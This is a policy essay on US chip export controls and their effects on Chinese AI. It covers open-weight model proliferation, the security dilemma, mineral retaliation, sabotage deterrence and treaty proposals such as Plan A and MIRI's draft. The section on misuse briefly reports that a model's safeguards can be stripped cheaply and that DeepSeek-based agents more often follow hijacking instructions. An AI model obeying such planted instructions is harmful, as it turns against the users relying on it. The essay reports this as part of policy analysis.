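In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek complained about the chip ban but didn't connect it to the company's openness. He explained the openness by saying that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that publishing helps to attract talent and is more a cultural act than a commercial one. That omission is weak evidence against a connection, since few founders would tell customers that they lack the capacity to serve them.

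Explanations other than the chip shortage are also plausible. Meta had plenty of chips when it published its Llama models, and a company that is behind may give away a product that the leader sells. The Chinese government also encourages openness. Webster traces the government's phrase "open source and openness" to a national AI plan from 2017, five years before the main American chip controls.

The timing also doesn't show whether the controls encouraged Chinese companies to publish. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022, the American controls in October and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November. Chinese companies became short of chips and discovered how far behind they were at almost the same time, and either could have encouraged them to publish.

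Differences between Chinese companies offer a little support for the shortage theory. ByteDance, one of Nvidia's largest Chinese customers, has kept its leading models closed, while smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have published theirs. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has kept the large Max versions closed. However, ByteDance and Alibaba have well-known products and millions of customers, so they have less need for the publicity that comes from publishing models.

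The chip shortage probably makes open release more attractive to companies that already had reasons for it. If so, relaxing the controls might lead some of them to close their models, but it wouldn't end the practice.

### Beijing's second thoughts

The Chinese government could end open release more directly. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as a ban on publication, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. In a speech nine days later, Xi called for more openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control.

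In October China's government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as writing malicious code, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Technology that companies had already published as open source would be exempt. The ministry invited comments until 15 November.

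Beijing's draft rules on AI exports cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. They do not cover access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's servers (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). If Beijing applied the rules strictly to new models, Chinese companies would have to serve foreign customers themselves, which a shortage of chips makes difficult. American chip controls would then limit how many people abroad could use the best Chinese models.

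The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Some developers' new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. These terms may bring in revenue, but they won't deter a criminal who has downloaded the model.

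### How widely people use them

By March 2026, more developers had built on Alibaba's Qwen than on any other family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models, the share of queries going to Chinese open models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, according to the newsletter Memorandum. The newsletter also quotes the investor Martin Casado's estimate that about 80% of American startups that build on open models use Chinese ones. His estimate excludes the many startups that use only closed models.

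The House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use these models. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and for summarising roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

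Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely people use the models. The models' origin isn't always obvious either. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released its Composer 2 model and only later disclosed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi (Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to fund American open models. They found that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and because American developers offer no equivalent. This suggests that the models' popularity depends partly on decisions by American companies, which, as Webster notes, keep even their older models closed.

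### Evidence of misuse

The spread of these models is dangerous proliferation only if it gives criminals or hostile states an ability they would otherwise lack, so ordinary business use doesn't count. In July 2026 American and British government testers judged that Kimi K3, Moonshot's best model at the time, was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. But by September an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open model could write complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees add that a user could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

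Five months is less than half the time the trillion-parameter model would take to fall under a 1,000-chip threshold, even at the 13-fold rate. A published model can shorten the time governments and software companies have to prepare for a new danger.

The most serious case in the House report comes from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but not that the attack would have failed without one. Closed models have helped attackers too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. But Anthropic could close the group's accounts, whereas DeepSeek can't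 cut off access to a model that someone has already downloaded.

A June report by CNAS (2026) found that Chinese systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive hacking. It also notes that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions from outsiders trying to hijack them. The immediate danger is therefore to the people who use these agents.

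### Whether controls slow the spread or speed it up

Chip controls could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities by making Chinese models weaker, but they could also speed it by making Chinese developers more likely to publish their models. Suppose a leading American company develops a dangerous capability, and a Chinese laboratory matches it three months later without controls or nine months later with them. The laboratory then has a 50% chance of publishing its model without controls, or a 90% chance with them. If nobody publishes, falling costs spread the capability after 24 months anyway.

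| Who could publish | Average time until the capability spreads, without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 13.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Five laboratories deciding independently | 3.7 months | 9 months |

With one laboratory, the controls speed up the spread by three months. With five, at least one will almost certainly publish whether or not there are controls, so the controls mainly delay the capability, by about five months. These numbers are invented, but they show that the critics' argument is weaker when several laboratories could publish. China has at least four laboratories that have published advanced models: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

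The argument becomes stronger if the laboratories' decisions depend on Beijing, because the government can stop all of them from publishing at once. It then matters whether chip controls make Beijing more willing to let them publish, and Webster suggests they might. Cheap open models undercut American companies' prices, which could appeal to Chinese leaders who want to retaliate against the controls.

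### Smuggled chips, rented chips and imitation

Smuggling is hard to measure. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central estimate. Rhodium Group's projections for 2027, described earlier, imply that smuggling, remote access and H200 licences will together provide about half the computing power available to Chinese companies.

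If smugglers can get an estimated 140,000 chips into China in a year, chip controls probably won't stop a criminal group from getting the 16 it needs to run a large model. Controls can still raise the price and risk of buying the thousands of chips that a country or company needs for training.

Tracking where chips are doesn't reveal who is renting them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to the use of controlled chips over a network. The Commerce Department's November rule, described above, also covers some of this use. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to verify their location, much as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

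Neither bill would stop distillation, which lets a company with few chips benefit from compute another company has already used. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In July the director of the White House science office said Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

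The House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. A group of technology companies disagreed in an open letter that OpenAI later signed, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. The companies rejected the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material. They argued that every major laboratory uses distillation and that governments should deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws.

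Nobody has published a good estimate of how much weaker Chinese models would be without distillation. If distillation matters as much as the committees believe, chip controls will limit proliferation less than one would expect from the shortage of compute, because a Chinese lab can train a model on the outputs of an expensive American one and then release it for free.

### Where other countries turn

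Restrictions can also affect countries they don't target. A company in Brazil or Indonesia that fears losing access to American technology has a reason to use a Chinese alternative, even if it is somewhat worse. The withdrawn diffusion rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries, raised this concern about hardware, and in 2026 the US government gave customers a similar reason to worry about losing access to models.

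On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. As Khawam explains, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut off the models for everyone. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says they were unavailable for 18 days, and argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed the world that Washington could switch off American AI.

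Competitors noticed, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to a July article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The article argues that the episode damaged trust in American suppliers around the world. Sakana's advertisement shows that a customer who leaves an American supplier doesn't have to choose a Chinese one.

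It is hard to tell how many customers switched because of the shutdown, since Chinese models were already spreading quickly. Three months earlier, Qwen was the most widely adapted model family on Hugging Face. CEPA's *AI Confusion* attributes the move by American and European startups mainly to price. Kimi K3 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and was not far behind it in performance.

Third countries can switch to Chinese models much more easily than to Chinese chips. Huawei makes too few chips to supply both China and most of the world, but anyone can download Qwen or Kimi and run it on American hardware. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's strength in chips and cloud services is helping Chinese models spread. For now, limiting chip sales to a third country is therefore more likely to leave it with less compute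 than to make it switch to Huawei. But limiting its access to American models may lead its companies to switch to Chinese ones within days.

A country that uses a Chinese model doesn't necessarily become dependent on China, because it can keep a downloaded copy even if Beijing stops new releases. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access at once. Another article in Lawfare warns that dependence may come later, through the chips, cloud services and technical support that go with the model. It compares open models to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia took years to regain bargaining power, which it did by bringing in a second Chinese supplier.

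## How controls and their enforcement can provoke a rival

Chip controls can change what a rival government wants as well as what it can build. A government that had treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth might conclude, after losing access to chips, that it needs powerful AI for its own security. Critics think the United States risks pushing China to that conclusion. Supporters reply that China's ambitions predate the controls.

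### The security dilemma

The standard account of the security dilemma is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have few ways to protect themselves without alarming others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping safe, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever British leaders intended.

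The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell the difference | Doubly dangerous, because even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A milder dilemma, in which both sides can still be secure |
| Others can tell the difference | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

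A state's vulnerability also matters, because one that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, but supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Governments would face the same choice over superintelligence if they believed that the first state to have it could disarm the others.

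Chip controls are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A rule that keeps chips from the Chinese army also keeps them from Chinese hospitals, so Chinese officials can't easily tell whether Washington wants to limit China's weapons or its development. The confusion could produce a spiral in four steps:

1. The United States restricts chips to protect itself.
2. Chinese officials interpret the restriction as an attempt to contain their country.
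3. They start to treat AI as a matter of national security, with more money, secrecy and state direction.
4. American officials take this response as proof that China was racing all along, and tighten the controls.

The second step becomes more likely as controls expand. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that restrictions meant for a few sensitive technologies have spread to much of the chip and computing industry. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China’s Head*, an article in a political science journal, describes a shift from containing China defensively to inflicting heavy losses on it.

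The spiral explains China's behaviour only if the controls changed it. Good evidence would be spending above the earlier trend, new secrecy around AI projects, or a response that eased when the controls were loosened. If China's plans were much the same before the controls, ordinary ambition is a better explanation.

### Chinese plans before and after October 2022

Most of the statements below come from the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. The wording of the 2026 plan comes from Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

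| Date | What Chinese authorities said or did |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | A national AI plan listed theories of general AI among its research goals |
| October 2018 | Xi called AI a strategic lever for winning the global competition in technology |
| 2020 | Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI |
| *October 2022* | *The United States imposed its main chip controls* |
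| May 2023 | Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI, including shared computing power |
| April 2025 | Xi urged the Politburo to gain the advantage in AI and called for hardware and software under China's own control |
| August 2025 | The "AI+" plan set out goals for using AI across the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| March 2026 | The new Five-Year Plan called for exploring paths to AGI |

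China's leaders clearly wanted to lead in AI before October 2022. But Xi's 2018 speech came six months after Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts, so it doesn't show what China would have wanted without American pressure. Lim and Ferguson's *Conscious Decoupling* was already describing a "technology security dilemma" after the United States blacklisted 28 more Chinese organisations in 2019. The 2022 controls may have intensified a spiral that had already begun.

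Spending on chips did accelerate. Measured in yuan, the second phase of the state investment fund described earlier was about 47% larger than the first, and the third, which began in 2024 with roughly $47 billion, was about 69% larger than the second. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chip-making equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, just after the United States restricted more of that equipment, while total chip investment fell slightly. Chip factories get more expensive with each generation, which could account for part of the increase.

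The best-supported change after 2022 is therefore that China came to treat its chip supply as a security problem. A government can want its own chips for that reason without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and say that China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest it is trying to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and companies linked to the United States had created almost all of the race narrative. Some of those companies would profit from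 policies that favour a race.

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose a race, start a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. They want the country to invest in safety research and share the results, including with China. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would have hurt both countries.

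The Jamestown Foundation disagrees about China's aims, arguing that AGI has moved from a distant research goal to an explicit part of national policy, alongside the wider use of AI in the economy. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Part of this disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian thinks that was a safe reading in 2017. The 2026 plan mentions general-purpose models separately, so the term probably means AGI there. The AI+ plan is weaker evidence that China is seeking AGI. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, pointed out that the plan's text mentions neither AGI nor chips. The Jamestown Foundation counts the plan as a step towards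 AGI because it promotes AI agents and large models, but these are also useful to a government that only wants economic growth.

Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not convinced that it is near and decisive. Brookings similarly finds that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and robotics, with exceptions such as the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Companies may be racing even if their government isn't. The Chinese developer MiniMax announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. Neither described its work as a path to self-improving AI, though American companies would probably see it as one. By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,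 2026). That month the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival but didn't call for a slowdown.

Rendall and colleagues rely on public behaviour, which would reveal little about a secret project. One of the signs they use has also become less clear, because Beijing has proposed limits on AI exports. It says the limits are meant to prevent misuse, but a government that wanted to protect a lead would introduce similar rules.

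On current evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier, and their government supports them but has not made superintelligence its main goal. The controls may even have steered some research away from the fastest route to AGI. Qian suggests that the chip shortage gives Chinese scientists a reason to favour theories in which AGI comes from robots learning in the physical world, which takes longer but depends less on computing power. This would be the opposite of what the security dilemma predicts, though many of those scientists may simply believe that intelligence needs a body.

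### Choke points and domestic rules

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also by Triolo, criticises the policy of using choke points, meaning supplies that a few countries control. He says compute governance began as a way to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI and turned into a policy aimed at China. He thinks American officials never properly considered how China would respond. He blames the controls for costing chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoking Chinese retaliation, and blocking international safety rules, which can't work without China.

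Triolo also says that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no links to its army. American officials doubt that this separation would last if the army wanted a company's technology. Their doubt is reasonable, but no Chinese company could fully dispel it. In a security dilemma, suspicion like this pushes both sides to prepare for the worst.

Talk of an AI race can also affect a country's own safety laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the argument that a country must drop its safety rules to win. For example, the US House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. In its advice to the White House that year, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

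Abiri replies that the speed gained this way adds little security, because AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, although more recent estimates of a growing American lead, described earlier, weaken that example. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, in which case dropping them might not speed up development.

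In these examples, politicians and companies use China as an argument against regulation, but the rules might have failed anyway, since companies also oppose regulation when they have no foreign rival. The argument doesn't always win, as when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban.

Chip controls need not encourage this kind of deregulation. A government that expects its controls to slow a rival can adopt stricter rules at home with less fear of falling behind, which is part of Amodei's case for combining controls with slower development. The danger comes from politicians who see the controls as one way to win a race and domestic safety rules as an obstacle.

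### Retaliation through minerals

China has its own choke points. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many precision machines. It also produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, which go into some chips. Several Chinese restrictions on these materials followed American measures within days.

| American measure | Chinese response |
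|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: restricted memory and chip-making equipment, and blacklisted 140 companies | 3 December: banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: announced large tariffs | 4 April: required licences to export seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | 9 October: extended rare-earth licensing to foreign goods with small amounts of Chinese material, with special checks on advanced chips |

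China's rare-earth restrictions are the clearest evidence that controls provoke a response, although China imposed the April 2025 licensing requirement over tariffs. Shortages soon followed, and Triolo mentions stoppages at electric-vehicle makers. He expects Western countries to spend years building their own mineral supply chains. American chip controls have likewise pushed China to build up its own chip industry.

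Retaliation can also restrain a rival. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended its October restrictions and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Each government had found something the other badly needed, and this mutual vulnerability may discourage new controls, but only until one side finds other suppliers.

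Controls don't always provoke a rival, and they are less alarming if the rival thinks a faction, rather than the whole government, is behind them. In November 2026, days after the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again, Xi broke with nearly fifty years of practice to greet Trump at Shenzhen airport, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, and the suspension of the mineral ban was due to end that month. But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blamed the new rules on divisions inside Trump's administration, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with him.

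### Does losing Taiwanese chips make war more likely?

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war would probably stop TSMC's production even if its factories survived, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers.

Critics of the controls argue that the controls removed one of China's reasons to avoid a war over Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy the best chips made there, a war would have cut off their supply. Now it would mainly hurt their American competitors. This follows from Jervis's point that other states have little leverage over a state that would lose little from a breakdown in relations.

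The fear of falling behind could be a stronger motive. Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to building AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. Stopping TSMC's production would slow the United States, even though it would not give China any chips.

Supporters reply that controls make a war harder for China to fight by keeping advanced chips out of its weapons and military planning. A chapter in the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* suggests restricting chip-making tools and components instead of finished chips. Chinese factories that depend on foreign parts could lose them in a war, and that risk could help deter an attack. China also still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan.

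The loss of AI chips by itself probably makes little difference to whether China goes to war. Suppose a war would do China 1,000 units of harm, including 50 from lost chips. If controls reduced the 50 to 30, the total harm would fall by only 2%. If China's leaders feared that the United States was about to become unbeatable, that fear could matter far more. The controls are therefore most likely to increase the danger of war if American officials present them as a way to win a decisive race.

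Continuing to sell China some Taiwanese chips would preserve part of its incentive to keep the peace. But Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, which TSMC makes, so China is also weakening that incentive itself.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten force against each other's AI projects. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would respond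 and to build data centres away from cities.

MAIM appeals to people who doubt that rivals will ever sign a treaty, because each state needs only its own spies and weapons. But it is harder to make work than nuclear deterrence. Everyone can see a nuclear attack, and the victim can retaliate afterwards, whereas sabotage has to happen before the dangerous system exists, when states may not know which training run will produce it.

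Suppose a rival has a 70% chance of spotting the decisive project in time, a 50% chance of deciding to attack it, and a 60% chance of doing enough damage. The rival would then stop the project only 21% of the time. A government that expected the project to bring it world dominance might accept that risk. A rival could also mistakenly attack a data centre that was training a harmless model.

Rendall and colleagues cite several critics, including Wildeford and Delaney, who concluded that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they say this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States did accept a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a rival from gaining an advantage.

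Few leaders would start a war over something they regard as science fiction, so disbelief in superintelligence may be keeping the peace for now. Jervis similarly argued that the vulnerable bombers and missiles of the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how much they could gain by striking first. Warnings about superintelligence could therefore make governments more willing to attack another country's AI, even if they also make governments more careful with their own.

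Chip controls would make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lopsided. The United States, as the leader, would have more large data centres to lose, and China would have more reason to sabotage them because it couldn't catch up by buying chips.

### Enforcing a worldwide limit

A strict international limit on AI would reduce the fear that a rival is about to win, but someone would have to enforce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who favours a worldwide ban on large training runs, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. An attack on a nuclear power's data centre could cause the kind of catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent.

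The record of nuclear non-proliferation supports this worry, because force has mostly been used against states that couldn't strike back with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty that same year and built nuclear weapons, and nobody attacked it.

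AI would be harder to police than nuclear material. Companies use advanced chips for thousands of ordinary purposes, so inspectors would have to look into much more of the economy. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, enforcers would also have to watch more places and might have to intervene more often.

Small yearly risks also add up. If enforcement carried a 1% chance of a major war each year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Nobody knows the real figure, but a ban meant to last for decades would need a much lower yearly risk than a two-year pause to carry the same total risk.

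These objections are strongest against a limit that some great power rejects. If the United States and China both wanted the limit, they could cut off chips to a smaller violator before anyone considered bombing it. The risk from enforcement also has to be weighed against the risk that an unrestricted race leads to war.

### Controls as a bargaining chip

Supporters also answer the charge of provocation by arguing that a government withholding something valuable can offer it in return for concessions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that gave verified assurances about how they regulate advanced AI could buy the best chips. The paper concedes that China might see this as hostile, but points out that existing controls offer China no comparable way to regain access. Advanced chips are also hard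 to stockpile, so a country that broke its promises would soon be hurt by losing access to new ones.

Such an offer works only if the rival wants the chips, can't replace them soon, and believes that the seller will keep its word. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the last two. It argues that smuggling and better algorithms weaken the controls, and describes American policy as inconsistent. Trump allowed H200 sales with a 25% tariff while Congress tried to tighten the controls. Chinese negotiators would have little reason to accept lasting limits on AI in return for chips that a new rule or administration might soon take away.

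The H200 decision also used up some of this bargaining power, because Washington asked for a share of the sales revenue when it could have asked for inspections or safety commitments. Beijing then held back most of the approved chips, which showed that it could make its companies wait for them.

The AI talks of 2026 are the best available test. They began in May with the main controls in force and continued after the November rule, so Triolo was wrong to say in 2025 that American policy would keep blocking progress. It is much less clear whether the controls helped. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted in September that the first round had ended with nothing signed and that the licensed chips still weren't shipping. The two governments later agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither announced any exchange of chips for restraint.

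Garcia Herrero's remark that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" suggests that the controls give Washington some influence. So far, Washington has used it mostly in trade disputes. In the 2025 truce, the United States gave up a new restriction on Chinese companies and regained access to minerals it could buy before the dispute. To get limits on AI in return for chips, it would have to make a specific offer while China still needed the chips, and keep the offer open long enough for Beijing to believe it.

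## How a verified agreement can stop a race

A government can agree to limit its AI development in exchange for limits on another government's, as well as in exchange for chips. If each side slows down on condition that the other does, neither has to fall behind, so both have much less reason to hurry. But each side has to know that the other has slowed down.

### Why restraint has to be mutual and checked

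If only the leader stops building stronger models, its rival catches up, which takes 12 months in Gan's main case. If both sides stop but continue safety research, the gap between them stays the same and the pause can last longer.

Most of the benefit of a joint pause comes from its extra length. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. If both pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 7%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish the takeoff period can protect everyone from the other's systems. Without that assumption, even the 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk.

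A promise to stop isn't enough because, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gains most by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. Courts can enforce a contract between companies, but states have no authority above them and mostly enforce arms control by responding to violations in kind. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a state that assumes its rival is cheating has an incentive to cheat too. A treaty could therefore collapse even if both governments signed it in good faith.

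An arms ban without verification can fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the convention's verification problems with those of AI. A laboratory can use much the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, just as a data centre can use the same chips for harmless and dangerous models.

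### Plan A

In July 2026 AI Futures Project, whose illustrative figures Gan uses, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for a verified agreement. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good choices while other governments, including China's, behave as they plausibly would. The group recommends this course of action, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

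The plan runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. Each declares its computing power, and new training runs stop while the two governments set up checks. Existing models keep running.
2. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They move existing chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter.
3. In the early 2030s companies resume training under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time.
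4. In 2035 they pause at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to study how to make more powerful AI safe. They go further in 2040.

Under a rule called Total Research Transparency, companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. They don't publish the weights, because a secret project could build on them and terrorists could remove the safeguards. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the reasoning that the rule lets each side see what the other is researching and ask for a ban on anything it dislikes.

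The plan also tries to keep either country from gaining by cheating, by putting new data centres where their owners can't defend them. China builds its new ones in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement fails, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips there before the forces arrive. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

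The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept the deal because it is behind and has more to fear from the race. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* as an enforced tie that favours China. The United States would give up its lead, and the project expects strong opposition from the leading American AI companies. The scenario assumes that American leaders act wisely and agree to the deal anyway.

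### A draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes a stricter agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty and comment on each article. They want development to stop until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades.

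The treaty sets its main limits in operations:

- It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a hundredth of the 1.2 × 10²⁶ in the example used throughout, and about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10²³ operations.
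- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored site.

The limit on clusters makes the limit on training harder to break. At the speed assumed earlier, anyone who kept to the cluster limit of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They expect this to be controversial, but argue that better algorithms would otherwise defeat a limit on compute. The compute a model needs falls steadily each year, and it can also drop suddenly because of a single invention such as the transformer, which they credit with a sevenfold reduction.

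The United States and China would form an executive council, which could add members later. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Countries outside the treaty couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the violator's project.

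Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and could expose sensitive information. Because existing chips would stay in use, a country that left the treaty might be able to build dangerous systems quickly. They saw no political will for such a treaty in 2025 and suggest approaching it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

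| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Slow development to a shared, supervised pace | Halt progress towards superintelligence |
| Expected length | About a decade | Possibly decades |
| Large training runs | Allowed up to a shared ceiling on capability | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research into better methods | Allowed, but companies must publish it | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence |
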